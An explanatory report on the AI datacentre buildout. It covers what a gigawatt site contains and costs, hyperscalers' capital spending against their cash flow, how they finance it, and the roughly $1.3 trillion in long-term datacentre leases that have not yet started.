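# The AI datacentre buildout: capital spending, long-term leases and gas power as constraints on AI growth

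## What an AI datacentre is made of and what a gigawatt costs

An AI datacentre is a building, or a group of buildings close together, full of computers that train AI models and run them for users. Companies have used datacentres for decades to host websites and store records, and AI datacentres differ mainly in how much electricity they need. Engineers measure large sites in gigawatts (GW), each equal to one thousand megawatts (MW). Epoch AI, a research group that measures datacentres from satellite photographs and permits, estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) that 1 GW is enough for about a million American homes. By November 2026, a few sites had passed 1 GW and companies were building many more, most of them in the United States, at tens of billions of dollars each.

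The sites are this large because better models have so far taken more computation. The computation used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The pace of AI progress therefore depends partly on whether companies can pay for these sites and get electricity to them.

### Inside the building

The basic unit is the rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall that holds a stack of servers (individual computers). One standard rack, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most of the arithmetic, and 36 ordinary processors that direct them. The GPUs sit close together because they have to exchange data quickly. Switches and cables connect the racks so that thousands of them can work on the same AI model. According to Epoch AI, a rack like this draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times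 as much as a rack in an ordinary datacentre.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which fans can't remove fast enough, so a liquid coolant runs through metal plates on the chips. The coolant passes its heat to water, which flows out to chillers that work like very large refrigerators. Some sites then release the heat by evaporating water in a cooling tower, while others blow outside air over the chiller's coils, which uses much less water. This cooling equipment has to stand outdoors, so satellite photographs reveal a lot about a site's size.

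Electricity reaches the site at high voltage, from the grid or a power plant next door, and a substation lowers the voltage. Diesel generators supply power during outages, and the plans for one site that Amazon is building for the AI developer Anthropic include 238 of them. Diesel generators could not power the site day to day, because US air-quality law puts heavy permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and a gigawatt of generators might emit that much in a few hours.

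### IT power and site power

Companies quote a site's size as either IT power or site power, and confusing the two can throw off a cost comparison by about a third. IT power is the capacity available to the servers and the network between them. Site power also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) calculates site power by multiplying IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. A "gigawatt campus" in a press release may therefore have only 700 to 830 MW of IT power. The GPUs alone account for about 40% of all the power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

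Both numbers describe capacity. Actual consumption averages 60 to 80% of that in Epoch AI's database, because machines are sometimes idle or need maintenance.

### Who supplies what

Few companies do all of this alone. At Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas, OpenAI uses the computing power. OpenAI is a frontier lab, a developer of the most capable AI models, like Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI lists the owner as Oracle, one of the hyperscalers. These are the largest cloud and internet companies that build datacentres at scale (the others are Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta), and they either use their capacity or rent it out. Crusoe, the site developer, secures the land and permits, puts up the buildings and fits them with power and cooling. A chip supplier such as Nvidia provides the racks. The utility, the local electricity company, provides the grid connection and supplies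 power through it, though Abilene's plan was to start on its own gas generation. Lenders advance whatever the owner and developer don't pay in cash, in return for interest and usually a claim on the rent or the equipment.

Companies divide these jobs differently at other sites. Google designs its own AI chips, owns most of the sites it uses and runs its own lab's computing there. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company formerly called xAI, is a frontier lab that also rents datacentre capacity to its rivals. Epoch AI's September 2026 data list Anthropic as the user of its Colossus 1 site in Memphis and one of three users at Colossus 2. Neoclouds are younger companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. One of them, CoreWeave, runs chips for OpenAI at Denton, Texas, on a campus that a separate developer, Core Scientific, is expanding.

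### The price of one gigawatt

The newest estimate comes from Young Liu, chairman of the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, who said in June 2026 that a 1 GW site using Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation of racks, would cost up to $47 billion (Mujtaba, *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*). The site would hold 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, so the racks would cost $32.4 billion, or 69% of the total. The remaining $14.6 billion would cover the building, cooling, substation, generators and any networking outside the racks.

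Other estimates run from about $30 billion to $60 billion per GW, partly because some count IT power and others count site power. In November 2025 Epoch AI put the typical cost at $44 billion per GW of IT power, with $30 billion for IT hardware and $14 billion for everything else, including land and construction labour. It put the cost per GW of site power nearer $30 billion, although its usual ratio of 1.3 between site and IT power would give $34 billion. Liu, as quoted, did not specify whether the $47 billion was per GW of IT power or site power.

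The generation of chip matters more. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that Bernstein, a brokerage, estimated $35 billion per GW in late 2025. Bernstein assumed the older GB200 racks, at $3.4 million per rack for the computers and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around them. At those prices, $35 billion buys about 5,900 racks, with about $20 billion going to computers and $15 billion to infrastructure. Liu's estimate has almost the same infrastructure cost but puts the computers at $32 billion. Two estimates from different firms are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that almost all of the rise in the cost of a gigawatt comes from the computers.

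Nvidia's own figure, given on a 2025 earnings call, was $50 billion to $60 billion. Bernstein thought the company was looking ahead to later chips, and Liu's estimate partly supports that.

Estimates of the rack price also vary. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%, latest AI systems now cost $7.8 million* gives a Morgan Stanley estimate of $7.8 million for a Vera Rubin rack, about double the roughly $4 million for its predecessor, the GB300. Memory chips, whose prices have soared, make up a quarter of the Vera Rubin price. At $7.8 million a rack, Liu's campus would cost $42 billion. A campus with its own power plant would probably cost more than most of these figures imply, since Epoch AI, for example, assumes in its cost model that all the electricity comes from the grid.

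### The same gigawatt as a yearly cost

Chips make up an even larger share of a datacentre's cost over time than of its purchase price, because they don't last as long as the building. Companies spread the cost of each kind of asset in their accounts over a published "useful life". Alphabet's is six years for servers and seven to 40 years for datacentres.

Treating each part as a loan with equal yearly payments, like a mortgage, makes the two comparable. For an interest rate r and a life of n years, the yearly payment on each dollar is r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n). The table applies this formula to Liu's campus at an interest rate of 8%, with a life of six years for the racks and 20 years for the rest. The 20-year figure is well within Alphabet's range.

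| Part | Purchase cost | Life | Payment per dollar | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | $32.4 billion | 6 years | $0.216 | $7.0 billion |
| Building, cooling and power equipment | $14.6 billion | 20 years | $0.102 | $1.5 billion |
| Whole campus | $47.0 billion | | | $8.5 billion |

Racks are 69% of the purchase cost and 82% of the yearly cost. The yearly cost also depends far more on how long the chips last than on anything about the building. It rises by $2.8 billion if the chips last four years instead of six, but falls by only about $0.3 billion if the building lasts 40 years instead of 20. Whether chips hold their value for six years is disputed. Raising the interest rate from 8% to 12% adds $1.3 billion a year.

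Epoch AI's own model of 1 GW of IT power with GB200 racks also includes running costs. Its total is coincidentally the same, $8.5 billion a year. That rises to $13 billion if the IT equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven. In the model, each dollar of servers and networking costs 24 cents a year, and each dollar of building costs 13 cents. At those rates, Liu's campus would cost $9.7 billion a year. Liu puts hardware depreciation at six times a yearly electricity bill of $1.3 billion, or $7.8 billion a year, which equals the full $47 billion divided by six years, without interest.

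A finished campus that costs $8.5 billion a year costs its owner about $700 million for each month it sits without power, unless the racks can be moved elsewhere. The owner can therefore afford to pay a good deal more for electricity that arrives sooner.

### Capacity in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would have taken about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. It multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. The estimate includes chips that did not yet have a datacentre to house them.

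Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, gives only "tens of gigawatts" for mid-2026, but adds that datacentres' power requirements have been doubling about once a year. On that trend, 30 GW would have grown to about 57 GW by late November. Epoch AI's database then held 99 sites with a total site power of 20.4 GW. In September, when it held 86 sites, it covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If the sites now in the database account for 44% of the power, the world total is about 46 GW. Allowing for the growth in coverage since September would lower this estimate, while allowing for the newer and more efficient chips that the largest sites tend to have would raise it. About 50 GW seems a fair guess.

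The largest site in late November was Colossus 2, with 1,246 MW of IT power. Its computing capacity was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, a unit equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, came second in power with 1,037 MW, and had been first in Epoch AI's ranking earlier that month. Abilene has less power than New Carlisle, at 824 MW, but more computing capacity, with about 1.02 million H100-equivalents compared with 818,000, because its chips do more computation per watt.

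Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. In June it had found that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Better chips would explain the difference, because 3.3 divided by 2.3 is 1.4, and Epoch AI estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy efficient each year.

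Both trends rest on little data. The power trend is based on six records, two of which New Carlisle set by beating its own previous record, and each power estimate could easily be off by a factor of 1.4. The three sites on course to set power records in 2028 would have about half the power the trend predicts. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2,263 MW. Epoch AI treats this shortfall as weak evidence of a slowdown at most. For computing capacity, it expected a lull until the second half of 2027, then a return to trend as two sites of around 3.5 million H100-equivalents open.

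### From bare land to running chips

A datacentre project begins with securing land, permits and power. The time this takes varies. Ostrovsky says grid connections are the bottleneck that has pushed AI companies towards generating power on site.

Crews then clear the ground, put up the shell and install the chillers and electrical equipment. Epoch AI allows 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which covers fitting out the interior, installing racks and connecting the network. It allows longer if the cooling or power equipment is late. Large campuses open one building at a time, so they earn money well before they are complete. Abilene had 105 MW of IT power in September 2025, 211 MW that December and 824 MW by November 2026.

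The campuses that Epoch AI tracked in 2025 took, or planned to take, from one to 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of site power. Crusoe allowed about two years for Abilene, where about 3,000 people were working in July 2025. xAI had Colossus 1 running in 122 days, but that was a first stage of about 140 MW, inside an existing factory.

Projects of this size do fall behind schedule. In November 2025 Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to pass 1 GW of site power in January 2026 and Colossus 2 to do so in February. Its later data put New Carlisle at that level in March and Colossus 2 by mid-June. Delays that short are within or close to the margin of error for dating a building from satellite photographs. The delay is clearer at Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio, which Epoch AI expected to reach 1 GW in May 2026. In late November it had 676 MW of IT power, which is less than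 1 GW of site power at either of the ratios of site power to IT power that Epoch AI usually uses.

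## Capital spending and the cash that pays for it

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta supply most of the money for these campuses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that their combined capital spending exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier and 22% from the previous quarter. Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. At Foxconn's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt, $210 billion would buy about 4.5 GW, though not all of the spending goes to datacentres.

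| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Change in a year | Plan for 2026 | Finance leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | +118% | about $220 billion | In the quarterly figure, not in the plan |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | +114% | $195–205 billion | Left out |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | about +30% | about $170 billion | New leases included |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | +80% | $135–145 billion | Repayments included |
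| Total | $210 billion | +84% | $720–740 billion | Mixed |

Alphabet's own release gives the same $51.4 billion figure as *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft's growth rate is calculated from what remains after subtracting the other three companies' figures from the total. Amazon's plan also covers robots and satellites, and its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or about 65%, of its capital spending for the quarter.

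In January, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend about $640 billion in 2026. The first three have since raised their plans. Microsoft cut its plan from $175 billion to $170 billion in October because other companies were late in delivering capacity to it. To meet their plans, Alphabet and Meta would have to spend very large amounts in the fourth quarter, $63–73 billion and $49–59 billion respectively. More late deliveries could push some of this spending into 2027.

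Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly", but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend $1 trillion that year. Analysts forecast an average of $790 billion for the sector in 2026 and $1.2 trillion in 2027, according to S&P Global figures cited in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026). The fund manager Vanguard reports a similar consensus of $777 billion and about $1.1 trillion, followed by almost no growth up to 2030. That plateau is weak evidence of a slowdown, because analysts' forecasts have been too low for some time. Their average forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to about $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* (2026).

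### Why the totals differ

Published totals for capital spending in 2026 run from under $700 billion to about $800 billion. They differ partly because some cover four companies while others add Oracle, and partly because they treat leases differently. Accountants treat a finance lease as a purchase, so the company records the asset and a matching debt when the lease starts, then pays over the following years. Microsoft counts new finance leases as capital spending, while Meta counts only the payments that reduce its lease debt, as EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026) explains. Reuters puts Amazon's third-quarter capital spending at $75.9 billion in cash, while Fitzgerald includes finance leases and puts it at $78.7 billion.

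Spending totals also depend on whether they cover financial or calendar years. Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so their "fiscal 2026" includes the second half of 2025, when spending was lower. FactSet (2026), a financial data company, expected the five hyperscalers to spend over $690 billion in cash in their 2026 financial years. For calendar 2026, it put company guidance close to $800 billion, but that figure also includes finance leases and equipment bought with customers' advance payments.

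### More computing or dearer parts

Part of the increase only pays for higher prices. FactSet expects the hyperscalers' spending on processors and servers to about double in 2026, to $380 billion, and attributes some of the increase to component prices, especially for memory. The contract price of a common memory chip, 16-gigabit DDR5, rose by about 450% between October 2025 and September 2026, according to Observer's *John Ternus’ First Major Stress Test as Apple CEO* (2026).

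None of these sources separates price from quantity, but a rough calculation suggests that higher memory prices could account for a little over a quarter of the $96 billion rise in quarterly spending. FactSet estimates that computing equipment makes up about 60% of capital spending, and memory is about a quarter of the price of a Vera Rubin rack. At those shares, memory would be 15% of the $210 billion, or about $32 billion. If its price rose as much as DDR5's, the same memory would have cost about $26 billion less a year earlier, or about $6 billion.

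That is probably too high. Vera Rubin brought in only about $20 billion of the $107.6 billion that Nvidia's datacentre business earned in its latest quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), and memory was probably a smaller share of the price of older racks. AI chips also use a different type of memory, whose price may not have followed DDR5's. So most of the increase in spending seems to go towards more computing, and perhaps a fifth of the increase goes towards higher memory prices. Other parts have also become more expensive, but a more expensive GPU is usually more powerful.

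### Epoch AI's forecast of when the cash would run short

Until recently, hyperscalers paid for all this spending out of operating cash flow, which is the cash a company's operations bring in before it invests anything. Free cash flow is what remains after cash capital spending. In June 2026, Epoch AI estimated when the combined free cash flow of the five hyperscalers would reach zero.

Epoch AI took both series from the companies' quarterly and annual filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, using the machine-readable labels in them. It left out new finance leases because a lease uses little cash when a company signs it. Oracle's quarters don't line up with the calendar, so Epoch AI assigned each one to the calendar quarter it overlapped most.

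It then fitted an exponential trend to each series by drawing the best straight line through the logarithms of the quarterly figures from the second quarter of 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, to the first quarter of 2026. Capital spending was growing by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%, so the ratio of capital spending to operating cash flow was growing by a factor of about 1.38 (1.70 / 1.23) each year.

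If that ratio is R at some date, the lines cross ln(1/R) / ln(1.38) years later. Epoch AI's trend lines cross around the third quarter of 2026, half a year after its data ended, which implies that spending on those lines was about 85% of operating cash flow when the data ended. One year after the crossing, spending would be 38% larger than operating cash flow if the trends continued.

The crossing date varied widely by company. Oracle had already crossed, and Amazon was crossing at about the time of the analysis. Alphabet would follow around the first quarter of 2027, Meta around the third quarter of that year and Microsoft around the third quarter of 2028.

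The combined date is fairly sensitive to the choice of data. Varying the start of the cash-flow trend between early 2022 and mid-2023 puts it anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026, and adjusting for seasonal variation delays it by about a quarter. A larger weakness is that the method only extends past trends and doesn't model whether AI spending will bring in more cash, as the companies are betting it will.

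### What happened

The same five companies' capital spending overtook their operating cash flow roughly when expected. They spent $556.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations, according to the Reuters analysis *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026). Their combined free cash flow was minus $14 billion, compared with $143.5 billion a year earlier. Spending had not exceeded operating cash flow before in data going back to 2011.

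Both trends had sped up. Operating cash flow grew by 29%, faster than the 23% in Epoch AI's fit, but capital spending doubled.

In the third quarter, free cash flow was about minus $33.5 billion at Amazon, minus $9.1 billion at Alphabet and minus $2.1 billion at Meta. Alphabet's had already turned negative in the second quarter, about three quarters ahead of its projected date, and Meta's turned negative a year ahead. One quarter's figures can be misleading, though. Alphabet paid a $5.2 billion European fine and put $3.2 billion into inventory, most likely for the AI chips it now sells to other companies. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been close to zero.

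Fitzgerald nonetheless finds that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had positive free cash flow of $62.4 billion over the twelve months to September. This total is consistent with the Reuters figure because it leaves out Oracle and includes the last quarter of 2025, when the companies were spending much less. The twelve-month total was $150.6 billion one quarter earlier.

Microsoft contributes the most to the four companies' combined free cash flow. Amazon (2026) reported free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the twelve months and Alphabet reported $19.7 billion, which leaves about $85 billion for Microsoft and Meta together. Oracle is in a much weaker position. The Next Web reports that its capital spending was 174% of its operating cash flow in the financial year to May 2026, up from 47% four years earlier.

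The gap between capital spending and operating cash flow will probably widen. According to Reuters figures quoted by The Next Web, the five companies' yearly capital spending will rise by $534 billion between 2025 and 2027, while their yearly operating cash flow will rise by $340 billion.

### How the companies fill the gap

The five companies' first cut was to share buybacks, in which a company spends spare cash on its own shares. Buybacks fell from $81.8 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $13.6 billion in the same months of 2026, by Murugaboopathy's count. Alphabet and Meta bought back no shares. Dividends rose slightly, to $37 billion, because shareholders expect companies to keep paying them.

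Companies can also spend their savings. Alphabet held $265.1 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss* (2026). That would cover a gap as large as the third quarter's every quarter for seven years. Spending the money costs only the interest it was earning, but leaves the company less to fall back on in a bad year.

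So far the companies have mostly chosen to borrow. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter and Alphabet raised $28.7 billion. FactSet found that new debt grew from 9% of the five hyperscalers' capital spending in the 2024 financial year to 32% in the twelve months to mid-2026, taking their total debt to about $700 billion. At an illustrative interest rate of 5%, the $76.8 billion that Amazon and Alphabet borrowed would cost them $3.8 billion a year, compared with their combined operating income of nearly $69 billion in that quarter.

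Interest is not yet much of a burden for the larger companies. According to FactSet, all of the five except Oracle have total debt of around one year's earnings (before interest, tax and depreciation) or less. Investors still want the bonds, though a little less than before. Orders for a $25 billion Amazon bond sale were 2.5 times the amount on offer, down from 3.2 times in March.

Oracle has much less room to borrow. The rating agency S&P lowered its credit rating to BBB- in July, one step above "junk", and a lower rating usually means a higher interest rate. Oracle raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in its last financial year and planned to raise about $40 billion more in this one.

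Selling new shares is the most surprising of these methods, because large technology companies had spent years buying back their own. In June 2026, Alphabet announced a share sale of $84.75 billion, the largest ever by a listed company. Only $44.75 billion of that, including $10 billion from Berkshire Hathaway, was for general purposes such as AI spending. The other $40 billion is a programme for selling shares gradually at the market price, mainly to cover taxes on employees' share awards, which Alphabet would otherwise pay in cash. The programme raised $12.4 billion in the third quarter. Meta plans a new class of non-voting shares.

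A company never has to repay money it raises by selling new shares, but existing shareholders end up with a smaller part of the company. Alphabet was worth roughly $3.9 trillion before its results in October, so selling the full $84.75 billion at that price would dilute them by only about 2%. Its buybacks had been shrinking the share count by about that much each year. The sale would therefore reverse about one year of buybacks and fund nearly half a year of capital spending.

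These figures leave out some spending, because the companies also sign long leases on other firms' datacentres and set up separate companies that borrow on their own account.

### Purchase commitments

A hyperscaler can reduce its planned spending, but it can't easily get out of purchase commitments, which are contracts to buy things such as servers, chips or electricity later. It discloses these commitments in its filings but records no debt until the supplier delivers. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924.4 billion in purchase commitments, more than four times its planned capital spending for 2026.

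*Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) breaks down Alphabet's purchase commitments. About $802 billion is in agreements with more than a year to run, many of which reserve suppliers' production capacity through 2032. Most of the rest is open purchase orders. Where the price or quantity can change, Alphabet counts the maximum, so the final bill may be lower. The total also includes commitments unrelated to datacentres, such as video rights. Energy contracts run for up to 26 years and generally require Alphabet to pay for a minimum amount of power, even if it doesn't use it.

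Alphabet owes $213.4 billion of this within twelve months, more than its capital spending plan for 2026. Some of that amount isn't capital spending, but the rest already commits Alphabet to much of the increase in capital spending it expects in 2027.

The other companies use different rules, so their totals can't be meaningfully added. Meta reports $454.5 billion of contracts that it can't cancel, including cloud capacity it will rent from others. Of that total, $121.4 billion falls due in 2027. Amazon reports $159.6 billion for property and equipment and another $94.8 billion for energy, content and software. The property and equipment figure excludes ordinary orders, which Amazon can generally cancel. Microsoft gives no total. All of these figures exclude leases that have not yet started.

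Companies sign long-term supply contracts because scarce parts go to the buyers who commit early. Microsoft warns investors that a long-term commitment may be the only way to get some supplies. Nvidia is making similar commitments to its own suppliers. These rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multiyear memory contracts. Because of such commitments, if demand for AI disappoints, spending will fall later than sales.

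### Whether cloud growth justifies the spending

The best evidence in favor of the spending is the growth in what customers pay to rent computing. Google Cloud's revenue grew by 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third, when it reached $30.7 billion. Its operating income rose from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion in a year, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). AWS revenue grew by 39% to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years, and Amazon projects growth of over 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Revenue at Microsoft's cloud, Azure, grew by 48%. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told analysts that demand still exceeds supply, according to Chittum's *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (2026).

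Comparing the extra profit with the yearly cost of the equipment helps show whether the investment pays, which growth rates alone don't. Alphabet spent about $160 billion in the twelve months to September. In the third quarter, about 65% of its technical spending went on servers and networking and 35% on datacentres. Using the same assumptions as the earlier gigawatt calculation (8% interest, a six-year life for servers and networking, and 20 years for datacentres), each dollar spent costs about 17.6 cents a year, so the $160 billion costs about $28 billion a year. At an annual rate, Google Cloud's third-quarter operating income was $30 billion higher than a year earlier.

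The result for AWS is similar. Its yearly operating income is up by about $26 billion. If AWS accounted for 70% of the $211 billion that Amazon spent, the yearly cost is also about $26 billion. On this rough test, both clouds' profits are growing just fast enough to cover their owners' recent capital spending. The test is a little harsh, since operating income is already net of depreciation on equipment in use. It also assumes that the extra profit lasts as long as the equipment.

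There are good reasons to doubt that it will. Some of Google Cloud's growth came from selling complete systems of its own AI chips, which brings in money once rather than every year as rent does. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) puts Alphabet's backlog of contracted future revenue at $567.7 billion, which is more than four years of Google Cloud revenue at the current rate. But FactSet warns that hyperscalers depend heavily on OpenAI and Anthropic, which are still raising money themselves. Amazon's backlog, at least, comes from a wide mix of customers, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *Amazon (Q3 Results)*.

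For now, profits also make the companies look stronger than they are, because they record depreciation in the years after they spend the cash. Alphabet recorded $8.4 billion of depreciation in the third quarter, and at the end of September it had $145 billion of assets not yet in service and so not yet depreciating. A full year of capital spending at the third-quarter rate would add about $26 billion to its annual depreciation, which is now about $33 billion.

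Growth is slowing at Google Search, which pays for much of Alphabet's capital spending. Search grew by 12% in the third quarter, down from 17% in the second. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13% the day after it reported these results, the largest one-day fall in its history, even though its cloud revenue had doubled.

Meta's case is the weakest of the four, because it has no established cloud business and has to earn its return through advertising and its own AI products. Its revenue grew by 26%. Excluding a $9.9 billion legal charge, its operating income rose from $20.5 billion to $22.9 billion, equivalent to about $9 billion over a year. If Meta bought the same mix of equipment as Alphabet, the $140 billion it plans to spend in 2026 would add about $25 billion a year to its costs. Meta expects Muse, its AI agent, to become more than ten times cheaper to run within a year. It was also reported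 in July to be planning a cloud business to rent out spare computing power.

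## Long-term datacentre leases

Hyperscalers also rent datacentres from other companies, often for 15 to 20 years. The landlord pays for the land, the building and its power and cooling equipment, and the tenant pays rent once it can move in. Cleanview's *The Third-Largest Data Center in America* explains that the tenant spreads the cost over many years but pays more in total. The datacentre in the title is a 921 MW campus in Virginia that belongs to QTS, a developer owned by the investment firm Blackstone. Building permits name Meta and Microsoft as the campus's main tenants.

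By November 2026, the five hyperscalers had signed about $1.3 trillion of leases that had not yet started. Almost none of this $1.3 trillion appears on their balance sheets, although it is nearly twice their total debt.

### From signing to rent

CNA's *Applied Digital signs $5.4 billion AI data center lease with hyperscaler* describes a typical lease, which the developer Applied Digital announced on 23 November. An unnamed hyperscaler will rent 150 MW of IT power for 18 years for $5.4 billion, an average of $300 million a year, or $2 billion a year per gigawatt.

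The landlord and tenant sign the lease before the datacentre is built, and the landlord uses the promised rent to raise money for construction. Applied Digital plans to start with equity from a partnership with Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and then borrow against the project. Lenders care a good deal about who the tenant is because the rent repays the loan.

Applied Digital expects to start handing over capacity in the first half of 2028, if it meets its construction milestones and secures its power arrangements and permits. In a lease of this kind, the tenant then installs its own servers and starts paying rent. After 18 years, the tenant can leave or extend the lease to a maximum of 33 years, which would bring the total cost to $12.7 billion. The extra 15 years would cost an average of $487 million a year, 62% more than the annual average for the first 18.

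Epoch AI estimates that everything in a datacentre except the IT hardware costs $14 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $1.4 billion a year over 20 years at 8% interest. The rent is roughly 40% higher than that. Some of the difference probably covers the landlord's running costs and rent increases over the term, so the true premium for leasing is smaller. In return, the tenant avoids spending about $2.1 billion on the building before it is ready to use.

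### Why the liability waits for the handover

Under US accounting rules, a tenant records a lease on its balance sheet on the commencement date, when the landlord makes the building available. Until then, the tenant does not owe rent because the landlord has not supplied the building. Purchase commitments work in much the same way.

When a lease commences, the tenant records the right to use the building as an asset and the present value of the rent as a liability. A lease signed in 2026 for a hall that opens in 2029 therefore reaches the balance sheet in 2029. Until then, the company discloses the promised rent in a note to its accounts as an uncommenced lease.

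After a lease commences, its accounting treatment depends on whether it is a finance lease or an operating lease, which is closer to ordinary renting. A lease is commonly classed as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the building's remaining useful life, or if the present value of the payments is at least 90% of the building's value. Both kinds put a liability on the balance sheet, while Microsoft's reported capital spending includes new finance leases but not operating leases.

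A lease's classification depends partly on the assumed life of the building, which Microsoft extended from 15 years to 25 for its datacentres in July 2026. A 15-year lease now covers only 60% of that life instead of all of it, so it can become an operating lease and drop out of capital spending. Microsoft's Amy Hood said the change lowered the company's expected spending for 2026 to about $175 billion, with its plans otherwise unchanged, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*. Because the newer figures leave out some leases that earlier ones would have counted, Microsoft's 30% growth in quarterly capital spending probably understates the growth in what it is building.

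The type of lease also affects free cash flow. Most of the payments on a finance lease count as debt repayment, so they don't reduce free cash flow as it is usually defined, whereas rent on an operating lease does. FactSet notes that Microsoft relies on finance leases more than its rivals do, which helps explain why its free cash flow has held up. Microsoft will lose some of that advantage as more of its leases become operating leases.

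### How much the hyperscalers have signed

In August 2026, Murugaboopathy reported for Reuters that the five companies' filings listed a total of $1.09 trillion in leases that had not yet begun, nearly four times the $285 billion of lease liabilities already on their balance sheets. *Leases Not Yet Commenced* (Sean, 2026) repeated the calculation in November and found $1.304 trillion.

| Company | August count | Latest filings in November |
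|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $329.1 billion | about $530 billion together with Amazon |
| Meta | $279.0 billion | about $356 billion |
| Oracle | $260 billion | $288 billion |
| Amazon | $137.2 billion | about $530 billion together with Microsoft |
| Alphabet | $85.2 billion | about $131 billion |
| Total | $1.09 trillion | $1.304 trillion |

Oracle's newer figure is for the end of August and comes from EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). The figures for Meta and Alphabet are based on the growth rates that Sean gives, 27.5% and 53.2% in one quarter, and the figure for Microsoft and Amazon is the rest of the total. Fitzgerald quotes a higher number from Alphabet itself, $152 billion, but that also includes "other obligations". Amazon's leases include warehouses, offices and aircraft, so its share of the total is a less reliable measure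 of datacentre leases.

The total has almost doubled in about nine months of filings, from the $662 billion that the rating agency Moody's counted at the end of 2025. Microsoft's uncommenced leases rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025, according to its accounts for that year, to $329.1 billion in June 2026. Most of Meta's latest increase comes from $68 billion of leases that it signed in July. BTW Media reports that these leases run for 18 to 20 years and start in 2027 and 2028.

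The leases' starting dates are spread over a decade. Oracle expects its leases to start by the end of its 2029 financial year, in May 2029, and generally to run for 15 to 19 years. Microsoft's leases start between its 2027 and 2034 financial years. In June their terms ranged from one to 20 years, and some still depended on contractual conditions, according to The Star's *Microsoft sees strong cash flow, lower capex* (2026). Meta's leases start between late 2026 and 2036, with terms of up to 30 years.

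### Why $260 billion of rent is not $260 billion of debt

These totals add up all future payments without discounting them. A loan balance excludes future interest, so it should be compared with the present value of the rent. For a yearly payment P, an interest rate r and a lease of n years, the present value at the start of the lease is P × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r.

Suppose Oracle pays its $260 billion evenly over 17 years, the middle of its range. The rent is $15.3 billion a year. At 6% interest, each dollar of yearly rent is worth $10.48 when the leases start, so the whole commitment is worth about $160 billion. Several changes would lower that number:

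- If the rent rises by 3% a year but still adds up to $260 billion, more of it comes late, and the value falls to $154 billion.
- At 8% interest and with even payments, it falls to $140 billion.
- If the leases start two years from now, $160 billion at the start is worth $143 billion today.

Microsoft's accounts show the same effect on real leases. In June 2025, Microsoft owed $60.5 billion in future payments on finance leases that had already started, and recorded a liability of $46.2 billion for them. The reduction is smaller than in the Oracle example, as expected if Microsoft's leases had fewer years left to run.

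At Oracle's ratio, the five companies' $1.3 trillion in lease commitments would be worth roughly $800 billion when the leases start, still more than all their existing debt. A tenant can't easily get out of these leases if it doesn't need the space, so lenders have good reason to treat them much like debt once the buildings are ready.

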